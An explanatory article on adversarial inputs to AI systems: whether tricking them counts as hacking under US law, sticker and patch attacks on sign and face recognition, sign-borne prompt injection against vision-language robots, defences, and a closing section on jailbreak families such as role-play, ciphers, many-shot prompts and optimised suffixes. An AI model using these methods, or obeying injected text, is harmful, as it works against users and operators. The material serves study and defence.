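# Adversarial inputs to AI systems and whether they count as hacking

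## What is an adversarial input, and why might it not be hacking?

An adversarial input is something shown, said or written to a machine learning system to make it produce an output that its operator did not intend. Stickers on a road sign can do this, as can printed spectacle frames, a sentence typed to a chatbot, or a line of text in an email that an AI assistant will read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that researchers had shown by 2004 that crafted messages could defeat learned spam filters. Security specialists and lawyers disagree about whether this is hacking, because the attacker often doesn't break into any system.

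Two ways of causing the same car crash illustrate the disagreement over whether adversarial inputs count as hacking. In the first, the attacker uses a flaw in a driverless car's software to get into its computer and rewrite the code that controls the brakes. The car passes a stop sign at speed and hits another vehicle. In the second, the attacker never touches the car, physically or over a network, but adds marks to the stop sign that make the car's vision system identify it as a speed limit sign. The car passes the sign at speed and hits the same vehicle.

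*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes an invented case in which an engineer at a driverless car company discovers how to deface a stop sign so that a car accelerates. The company's founder takes its own fleet off the road, then defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, where a collision injures someone. Three of the five authors had already shown that an image model could mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Calo and colleagues think US anti-hacking law would almost certainly apply if the founder had done the same harm by altering the car's firmware, the software built into a device, but they are much less sure that it applies to defacing the sign.

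### Models, prompts and agents

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples well. In use (deployment, or inference), the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model receives inputs that were not among the examples. Nobody tells the model that a stop sign has eight sides. Its answers may depend on the sides, the colour, or a pattern that no person would notice, and a large model has so many parameters that inspecting them seldom shows which one. Calo and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on pictures of blue flowers, which may class blue objects as flowers. Its test score will still look excellent as long as every test picture also shows a blue flower.

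A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as stop sign or speed limit, spam or legitimate mail, malignant or benign. A detector also reports where each object is in a scene.

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and generates text in response. People usually use a model through a product, which involves three parties: the developer, who trained the model; the operator, who built the product; and the user. One company can be both developer and operator. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar describe a typical arrangement in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (the CFAA is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking statute). A safety filter screens the user's message, the software combines what is left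 with the system prompt, the model generates an answer, and another filter checks the answer before the user gets it.

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as browsing, sending email or running code. The surrounding software carries out each action and adds the result to the model's next prompt. So when an agent opens a web page, the page becomes part of its input, no matter who wrote it.

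### Four kinds of adversarial input

Attacks on these systems differ in who carries them out, who suffers, and which rule they break.

| Attack | What it is | Attacker | Usual victim | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | An input that makes a trained classifier or detector give the wrong answer | Anyone who can put an object before the sensor or submit a file | The operator, and people who rely on the answer | None addressed to the attacker; the operator expected a correct answer |
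| Jailbreak | A prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse | The user | The developer, and anyone whom the output later harms | The developer's limits on output |
| Direct prompt injection | Text, typed in by the attacker, that makes an application depart from its instructions | The user | The operator | The operator's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Text with the same effect, hidden in content that the model reads | An outsider who controls a web page, document or email | Often the user | The user's or the operator's instructions |

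The altered stop sign is an evasion attack. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), a short paper that explains the law to engineers, gives another scenario, in which someone alters a cheque so that a bank's image recognition system reads a higher amount. An attacker can also make such an input without using mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues' examples of real evasion attacks include the case of a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Evasion is also the kind of attack where it is hardest to name a rule the attacker breaks. A camera on a public road captures whatever is in front of it, and nobody needs an account or a password to stand there.

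Jailbreaks and prompt injection at least involve an identifiable instruction. In a jailbreak, for example, a chatbot refuses to write a social media post in favour of drunk driving, but the user gets it to comply by rewording the request to defeat the refusal. Users who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt were using direct prompt injection, because they overrode what the operator wanted from the application. The two are not always distinct. If a company runs its own model and writes its prohibitions into the system prompt, one message can break both the developer's limits and the operator's instructions.

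Indirect prompt injection is easier to tell apart because the user is innocent. The attacker plants an instruction in a document or an email and waits for somebody else's assistant to process it. Vassilev and colleagues stress that in many cases the harm falls on the model's user.

Legal authors do not always follow this vocabulary. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, uses "prompt injection" for jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a chatbot's content restrictions. Albert and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for another jailbreak, in which a user extracts instructions for an explosive device from a model meant to withhold them. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 alert from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, applies its title phrase to hidden instructions in documents, emails, résumés and web pages. An argument that prompt injection is a crime might therefore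 concern a person misusing a chatbot from their own account or an outsider turning a stranger's assistant against its owner, and a reader may well feel differently about the two.

The categories also overlap. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, imagines a traffic camera that runs on generative AI and a person holding up a carefully worded sign that makes the system ignore a particular licence plate. The sign is both an evasion attack, because it is placed before a camera to produce a wrong report, and an indirect prompt injection, because it is an instruction planted in content that a model reads.

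The definition excludes two other attacks on machine learning. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, which changes the model itself. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* cites an experiment on a healthcare dataset in which poisoning altered the dosages of a tenth of the patients by 359%. Model extraction copies a model by querying it and building an imitation from its answers. This takes something of value from the owner but does not make the original model give wrong answers.

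### Breaking in and tricking

In its current sense, "hacking" means breaking into a computer system. The intruder steals a password or exploits a programming flaw, gets past a barrier meant to keep outsiders out, and then reads, changes or disables what is behind it. The intruder lacks authorisation, the legal term for permission to use the computer or a part of it. US lawmakers wrote this understanding of hacking into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, supposedly in response to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The word also has an older, friendlier sense, the deep technical exploration of computers without malice, which Calo and colleagues acknowledge and set aside.

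An adversarial input doesn't require breaking into the system. In Stanford CIS's *Hackers tricked a Tesla, and it's a sign of things to come*, Ryan Calo describes an attacker who instead works out how a model behaves and then influences it into making an error. Albert and colleagues compare this to burglary. One thief enters the house, while another stays outside and talks through the closed door, tricking the person inside into giving away confidential information. Security specialists call this kind of deception social engineering when the target is a person.

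The comparison to a thief at the door fits a chatbot better than a car. The thief talks to someone, as a user does with a chatbot. A person who defaces a stop sign only changes the street, which the car then misidentifies, and doesn't communicate with the car at all.

Security specialists also classify attacks by which property of a system they damage, whether or not the attacker gets inside. The three traditional properties are confidentiality (private information stays private), integrity (nobody alters information improperly), and availability (the system is ready when its users need it). A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline destroys availability, and specialists have long treated it as an attack even though the sender never gets inside.

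Judged by these properties, adversarial inputs can do the same kinds of damage as intrusion. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, collects demonstrations of prompt injection against commercial products and sorts them under the three headings:

- Confidentiality: a malicious email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to retrieve sensitive material from the recipient's inbox and place it, invisibly, in a link that sent it to the attacker when the recipient clicked. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.
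- Integrity: text planted in a Google Docs document made the built-in AI produce a scam message that urged the reader to call a phone number.
- Availability: an injected instruction, once in ChatGPT's long-term memory, made it refuse to answer anything further.

None of these attacks required anyone's password. A security researcher carried them out as demonstrations, so they show what the technique could do to those products at the time, but provide little evidence of how often anyone has used it to do harm.

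The altered stop sign is harder to classify. Rehberger defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification", and it is unclear what information the attacker has modified inside the car. The camera recorded the sign accurately, including the marks, and the attacker changed no files in the car's computer. Vassilev and colleagues define integrity differently for AI. They say an attacker violates it by forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants, which clearly covers a misread stop sign. They leave attacks on the underlying computers and platforms, such as the rewritten brake software, to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

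Jailbreaks also fit poorly into the traditional scheme. A chatbot that writes a forbidden post about drunk driving has leaked no secret, and it still works for everyone else. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth objective to the traditional three. They call it misuse enablement, which means getting around the technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use.

### One question in three parts

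Calo and colleagues asked in 2018 whether hacking now includes tricking. They warned that if this stayed unclear, harmful conduct might escape the criminal law, companies might have too little reason to make their products hard to trick, and researchers who test those products for flaws might stop for fear of prosecution. Their question contains three others, which different people must answer on different grounds.

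Engineers and the organisations that catalogue security flaws have to judge whether a system has one when a crafted input can fool it. They call such a flaw a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker can use to violate the system's security policy. The judgement is difficult because every model makes mistakes. Mud on a stop sign might cause the same misreading as a sticker, but the misreading caused by mud would count as ordinary inaccuracy, which Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their subject. Engineers have to decide whether the sticker exposes a defect that someone should report and repair, or only an ordinary error that someone went looking for.

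Legislatures and courts decide whether the attacker commits a crime, and the answer depends on what a statute says about access, authorisation, damage and intent. The technique alone is a poor guide. Calo and colleagues point out that make-up that defeats face recognition relies on similar technical principles to marks on a stop sign that mislead a car, though many people would regard the make-up as a reasonable way to protect one's privacy. A rule that covered everyone who deliberately misleads a machine would cover people who wear the make-up, and also researchers who try to mislead a car in tests to help prevent crashes.

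Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age*, a news report on the essay, asks who is responsible if an attacker crashes someone else's car by tricking its AI and the law does not call that hacking. Candidates include the carmaker, the fleet operator and, if a different company supplied the vision model, that model's developer. Calo and colleagues want companies to face pressure to build systems that resist such attacks, but they also warn against stretching anti-hacking law to cover every trick. They concede that these positions may conflict, and suggest that a regulator could penalise products that are too easy to fool without deciding that tricking them is hacking.

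The three answers can differ. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may commit a crime even if the software has no flaw. A carmaker could have a duty to its passengers to make cars that handle altered signs safely, even if whoever altered the signs broke no anti-hacking law.

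## How do stickers, patches and glasses fool cameras?

Someone designing an adversarial sticker first works out which changes to the picture will most affect the model's answer, usually using a copy of some model. Very small changes can be enough to alter the answer.

### Why small changes can flip a classifier

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and calculates a score from them. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs in pictures of 1,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A score above zero means a stop sign, and one below zero means a speed limit sign. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and one photograph of a stop sign scores +0.6.

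An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1, from +0.6 to −0.4, and the classifier labels the image a speed limit sign. Each pixel has changed by only a hundredth of the range from black to white, and a person probably wouldn't notice.

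Random changes of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.03 in this example, because about half would raise it and half would lower it. A classifier can therefore do well on grainy photographs and still fail on a picture that looks clean.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a picture has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. That total grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel is tiny. They argued that a plain linear model is therefore vulnerable if its input is large enough, whereas earlier researchers had attributed the weakness to the complicated, nonlinear behaviour of deep neural networks.

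A deep network has many layers of calculation and no single weight for each pixel. For such networks Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong and that training is meant to reduce. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. Adding η to the picture changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The formula treats the network as if it were linear for small changes to the picture.

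The method works well for such a crude approximation. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports error rates of about 63 to 69% when researchers applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

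It is less clear whether linearity explains the weakness of deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as the generally accepted one at the time. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption and found that a network's output was markedly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The gradient-sign attack works whether or not linearity is the reason.

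### Attacking a model from outside

Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, so an attack that uses it is called a white-box attack. Carmakers and surveillance companies seldom publish their models' parameters. A black-box attacker, who lacks the parameters, can send the system many inputs and study the outputs. The attacker can also design the attack on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

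Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial input. When they altered images of digits to fool one network and showed them to another, the second network misclassified 40.9% of them. It misclassified 89.4% when they tailored the attack to it, but the first attack required no knowledge of its parameters.

Attacks designed for one model also work unreliably on others. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack on eight sign detectors. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector its designers had used and mostly less than 5% of the time on the others. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist who designs patterns to confuse surveillance software, told Fast Company Middle East that "beating a single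 model is a solved problem for me". He is still looking for one pattern that works on many models.

### From the image file to the street

Changing every pixel slightly also requires access to the image after the camera takes it and before the model processes it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, point out that an attacker often can't get that access. Someone who has it has usually broken into the system already. An attacker on the street can change only the objects in front of the camera.

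*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles such an attack faces. Distance and viewing angle change as a car approaches a sign, and light and weather can change too. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. The camera's sensor won't register changes that are too faint, and a printer can't reproduce every colour a computer might choose. Attackers usually deal with these problems by searching for a single pattern that works on average across many pictures of the object, including real photographs and pictures with simulated changes in size, angle and brightness. The search also penalises colours that print badly.

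Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. It is a visible printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene and changes that part a great deal. The toy classifier shows why this can work too. Changing seven of its 1,000 pixels by 1.0 each, in the right directions, shifts the score by 0.7, from +0.6 to −0.1. As Kalidasu and Ganapathy describe the method, the designer holds the model fixed and adjusts the patch while a program pastes it onto pictures at random places and under random distortions, so that the finished patch does not depend on one exact position or camera.

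The best-known physical attack, which Calo and colleagues use as their example, targeted a stop sign. It comes from Eykholt and colleagues, who built two road sign classifiers of their own. One covered 17 common American signs and was right on 91% of its test pictures. The other, trained mainly on German signs, was right on 95.7%. The researchers used their full knowledge of each model to compute black and white stickers that looked roughly like graffiti or abstract art, then put them on a real stop sign.

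In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The first classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. The researchers then fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Without the stickers, the first classifier labelled the same sign correctly every time. Against the second classifier, the attack succeeded in 80% of the laboratory photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

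The set-up behind these numbers favoured the attacker, and some of the margins were thin. From five feet away at a slight angle, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30. The experimenters cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When they cropped less carefully, the rate at which the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer fell to 70% and 60%. They didn't connect either classifier to a car's controls.

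A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), appeared within months. A detector examines many overlapping regions of a whole scene, so a sticker has to work without a neatly cropped image. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool one widely used detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reviewed this exchange and concluded that attacks that work on image files often fail on physical objects.

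### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested altered signs on a car with a commercial sign reader. The signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions, and the paper describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Evidence from production cars stayed sparse for years. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) list six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used printed stickers or posters to make recognition systems miss signs or detect signs that weren't there. Only two of the six tested a production car, and each tested a single car model.

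Wang and colleagues therefore ran a larger test, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt the three published attacks that had looked most likely to transfer, including the one from the stop-sign study, and designed each on two surrogate models. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car. Not every car could read both signs, so there were 30 combinations to test. They ran each one three times on an empty rooftop car park.

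Two of the 30 worked, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when their attacks moved from one model to another. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred less than 20% of the time in the original work. So a production car can be an easier target than a research model, though none of the six versions of the attack worked on the other car that could read stop signs.

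The test was limited to cars moving at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because the estimate counts all the cars sold by five brands, and they had tested only one model from each of four.

They also found a reason for the low success rate that earlier work had missed. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, because their systems store a detected sign until the car has passed its location.

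This storage makes it much harder to hide a sign, because the car needs only one correct reading to store it, so the attack has to work every time the car might detect the sign. If a car had ten independent chances and the attack had a 90% chance of defeating each one, the sign would stay hidden only about 35% of the time. Successive video frames aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but averaging an attack's success over frames can badly overstate its effect on the car. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with storage included, some attacks that had seemed 50 to 90% effective fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

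By contrast, an attacker who wants the car to report a sign that does not exist needs only one false reading, because the car will then store it. If a false reading has a 10% chance of occurring at each of ten moments, it will occur at least once about 65% of the time.

The next large result was an attack of this kind by Ma and colleagues, who include two members of Wang's team. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or advertising but that sign-recognition systems report as traffic signs. They drove two production cars from leading brands past these pictures, ten times in each scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning when no such sign was there. Of 121 people who looked at pictures made to register as stop signs, 21% thought the pictures contained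 a real one.

Hiding a sign from a current production car is difficult, but planting a false one has worked almost every time on the two cars tested. How the cars would respond is less certain, because the experimenters recorded what the dashboard showed and did not test whether the cars braked. They tested a false stop sign's effect on driving only in a simulator, where the car stopped in all ten runs.

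### Faces and number plates

A face recognition system turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and reports a match if that list is similar enough to one it has stored. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes two aims an attacker can have. In dodging, the attacker tries to keep the system from matching them with their own record, for example when walking past a surveillance camera. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be matched with a particular other person, for example to open that person's phone or pass through a gate in their name.

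Impersonation is usually harder than dodging because it requires a specific wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. The plate-reader attack by Kalidasu and Ganapathy gives a rough idea of the gap. Their printed border around a number plate cut an open-source reader's accuracy by 60% in the best conditions, but made it report a number they had chosen only 18% of the time. They had full access to the reader's parameters and designed the border for one car, though commercial coding assistants wrote all the software and the border cost less than $100 to make. They argue that the border is legal on the road in Texas.

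The founding study on faces is *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Sharif and colleagues printed adversarial patterns on glasses frames and wore them in front of a camera. Glasses suit the purpose because they sit in the middle of the face and don't look odd. Eykholt and colleagues accept that the attack worked but note that the wearer's pose, distance and lighting hardly varied. Those conditions are fairly close to what a camera sees when someone stands at a gate, but not when someone crosses a station concourse.

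Later researchers tried other things people wear. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) cites attacks that use hats and face masks, and demonstrates its own printed patches on consenting participants in a controlled setting. Most work on make-up has aimed at impersonation, according to *Adversarial Camouflage*, and has proved difficult to carry over from pictures to real faces. That paper also describes a 3D-printed covering that can defeat both face recognition and the checks for fakes that many systems add. Many of these physical attacks need special equipment or a new design for each wearer.

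Two papers from 2026 suggest that the equipment is getting simpler. *From Pixels to Reality* uses an ordinary smartphone screen to display a patch that helps the user avoid recognition. The researchers tested it on commercial face recognition services and a real camera, without inside knowledge of the systems, and report that it worked better than earlier methods. *Ghost Attack* adapts Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage illusion in which a reflection seems to hang in the air. It used consumer electronics to fool five open-source face recognition models. The same images got past software that looks for fakes held up to the camera and software that looks for pictures blending two people's faces. One attack may therefore defeat both a face recognition system and the checks meant to back it up, though results from five open-source models are weak evidence about airport gates.

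Swearingen's project, noRecognition, develops patterns for cars and clothing that are meant to dodge recognition. In August 2026, his collaborators covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera in a demonstration for the security conference Def Con. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards. According to TechSpot, the camera still records everything, and the pattern only interferes with the software that identifies what is in the picture. A person watching the footage could easily find the patterned car. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, reports that the project had tested 31 million patterns and that large gaps remained between simulation and real use.

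### Signs that a robot reads as orders

The attacks described so far exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person. Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words that other software turns into movement. Such a model can read, so a sign can carry an indirect prompt injection, as in Schneier's imagined traffic camera example.

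In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. They assumed an attacker who knew the robot's task and system prompt but could not inspect the model. A sign with a plain order often failed. In one case, the driving system ignored a sign and stopped for pedestrians, then obeyed the same words in different colours. The researchers therefore used a search program to choose both the wording and appearance of the signs. The table gives the share of trials in which the model produced the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows are from tests on pictures the search program had not used, and the last two are from tests with printed signs and a small robot car.

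| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decisions | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

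In the robot car tests, another vehicle blocked the way, so the right answer was to stop. GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The attack's lower success rate on InternVL may not mean that InternVL is more secure. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to command because it recognises text better. Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred driving answer a third of the time. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* also stresses that success rates varied widely between models.

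Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. None of the tests used a car on sale to the public. The same weakness appears in newer work. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines written notes left in a robot's workspace. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers printed notices and appliance labels, but it feeds the text directly to the language model rather than through a camera, and so describes its success rates as an upper bound. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists attacks from 2025 and 2026, some tested physically and others only in simulation.

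A defence that looks for strange patterns is little use here, because the sign is ordinary legible text and robots need to read many signs. The model has to tell a sign it should obey, such as a stop sign, from one it should ignore. Burbano and colleagues leave defences to future work. Text attacks on chatbots raise the same difficulty.

### What defences achieve

Adversarial training is the oldest defence. The developer computes adversarial inputs against the model while it is learning and trains it to answer them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut their digit classifier's error rate on gradient-sign attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, and it slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. Training with random noise of the same size did almost nothing, for the reason the toy example suggests. But they tested the model on the kind of attack they had trained it on, and its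 average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%.

Anderson and Shumailov write in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that the method makes a model less sensitive to small changes, but noticeably reduces its performance and leaves it open to other kinds of attack. A patch that looks like a picture of a panda is a large change, so the method may not protect against it.

A certified defence provides a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a given input. The proof is short for the toy classifier. The photograph scores +0.6, and changing all 1,000 pixels by less than 0.006 each can't lower the score by 0.6, so no such change can flip the answer. Deep networks need much more elaborate methods. The guarantee covers only changes within the stated limit, so a proof about faint changes to every pixel does not cover a bright sticker, and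 a proof about small patches does not cover a large one. Burbano and colleagues suggest that existing provable defences against patches might extend to signs with text, but they did not test this.

Other defences try to find and remove the patch before the model gives its answer. Ma and colleagues tested three of these on their false traffic signs. The strongest cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs, which would make it useless in a car. The weakest let the system detect 97% of genuine signs, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. With the third, the attack succeeded 58% of the time. Blurring or compressing the picture first also helped somewhat, but didn't reliably stop the attack.

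An extra sensor should help, since a sticker that changes a sign's appearance doesn't change its shape or distance. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that a solid object stands at the roadside, but it is much less useful for reading the sign. Depth sensors can also be fooled. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken from slightly different positions, and a repeating pattern can cause it to match the wrong points. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to make one commercial camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close.

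The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a pattern of plain black and white stripes. Designing it did not require a gradient or a copy of the model. In a driving test, half a second of the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving software package. The systems the researchers attacked included one that combines stereo pictures with lidar. The best existing defences did not work, so the researchers propose a new one.

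Anderson and Shumailov would rather detect an attack than try to build a model that resists it. In one of their designs, the developer trains the model so that certain internal values never occur on normal inputs. If one does occur, the system raises an alarm and switches to a more cautious mode, which for a car may mean slowing down and stopping in its lane. Each copy of the model can have a different set of forbidden values, so an attack prepared on one copy may not work on another. This is probably the most practical approach for a car, but if the alarm makes the car stop, an attacker can stop it just by showing it a picture that triggers the alarm.

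### Use outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the road sign attacks described here, testing them on their own models, on cars they had arranged to use, or in simulators. The hostile acts against robots and driverless cars that Anderson and Shumailov collect are much cruder. People in California and Arizona have blocked self-driving cars, slashed their tyres and thrown rocks at them, and others have covered security robots with tarpaulins or smeared sauce on their sensors. The criminal case that US standards experts cite for face recognition also involved wigs rather than mathematically designed patterns.

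The existence of easier methods may explain part of this. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down, which works on human drivers as well as self-driving cars. Anderson and Shumailov expect that adversarial T-shirts and misleading chalk marks might appeal to student pranksters, while serious protesters, such as delivery drivers afraid for their jobs, might walk out in front of the robots to stop them.

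## How do jailbreaks and prompt injections work?

An attack on a language model needs only text. Nearly 2,000 people took part in a single contest to try such attacks. These attacks work partly because a model receives its instructions, its user's request and any document it has to read as one stream of text. They also work because training makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests but can't guarantee that it will.

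### From the user's message to the answer

Suppose a furniture shop runs a chatbot on a model rented from a developer, and a customer asks about returning a chair. An input filter, usually a smaller model, first scores the message for signs of a forbidden request, such as one for help with a weapon. If the score is too high, the software sends a stock refusal and the main model never receives the message.

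Otherwise the software assembles the full prompt. It begins with the system prompt, which might tell the model to discuss only furniture and never to offer a discount. Earlier messages in the conversation come next, then the new question, and often material that the customer didn't write, such as the shop's returns policy. Special markers show where each part starts and who supplied it. The software then cuts everything into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers.

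The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An output filter checks the answer and can block it. OpenAI also looks for misuse offline, so it may later detect a jailbreak that got past every filter.

The markers between the parts of the prompt are only labels. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a document, but every token in the prompt can still affect the answer. An ordinary computer can reserve part of its memory for data and block anything stored there from running. A language model has no such barrier, so a sentence in a document can have the same effect as a command from the user. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's admission that models sometimes struggle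 to tell a user's instructions from commands embedded in other text.

Schneier compares this to the old American telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so people could make free calls with a toy whistle. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found a reliable way to do that inside a language model.

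Refusals are also probabilistic. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, some of which covers dangerous subjects. They then train it further on sample requests, rewarding helpful answers to most of them and refusals of the harmful ones. This second stage makes a refusal much more probable when a request resembles the harmful samples, though, as with an image classifier, it is hard to find out which resemblances matter. The further training doesn't delete what the model learned in the first stage or add a rule that checks each request against a list.

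Many newer models also generate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on safety tests released with the model, says this reasoning helps models follow safety policies and resist attempts to get round them.

### Families of jailbreak

The most familiar jailbreaks use role-play and persuasion. A user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel, or claim a professional need for the answer. Developers train models to follow instructions, stay in character and be useful, but also to refuse harmful requests. These jailbreaks exploit the conflict between refusing and the other goals. Developers can't train models to refuse all such requests, because novelists and doctors have legitimate reasons to ask about poisons. Some users build up to the request over many messages, each only slightly bolder than the last, so that no single message closely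 resembles the examples the model learned to refuse.

Other jailbreaks put the request into a cipher, an odd format or a language with little text online. A model can learn to understand these from the huge first stage of training, but the examples in the second stage are mostly ordinary sentences in widely spoken languages. The model may understand a request well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse it. An input filter can also miss the request if it is a smaller model that can't decode the message. These jailbreaks should become less effective as developers add languages and formats to their safety training, though they can't cover every one.

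Attackers can also exploit long prompts. Models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, so a user can show a model ten invoices in the right format and ask for an eleventh. An attacker can instead fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model may continue the pattern. More examples tend to strengthen the effect, and a model that accepts longer prompts lets the attacker include more of them.

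Machine-optimised suffixes are the attacks most like the stickers on the stop sign. A program adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and repeatedly alters the string, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. An answer that begins this way often goes on to comply, because that is the most probable continuation. Tokens can't be adjusted slightly, as pixels can, so the program has to swap whole tokens, and it can use the gradient to estimate which swaps are worth trying. As with images, a suffix designed on a surrogate model may also work on the target.

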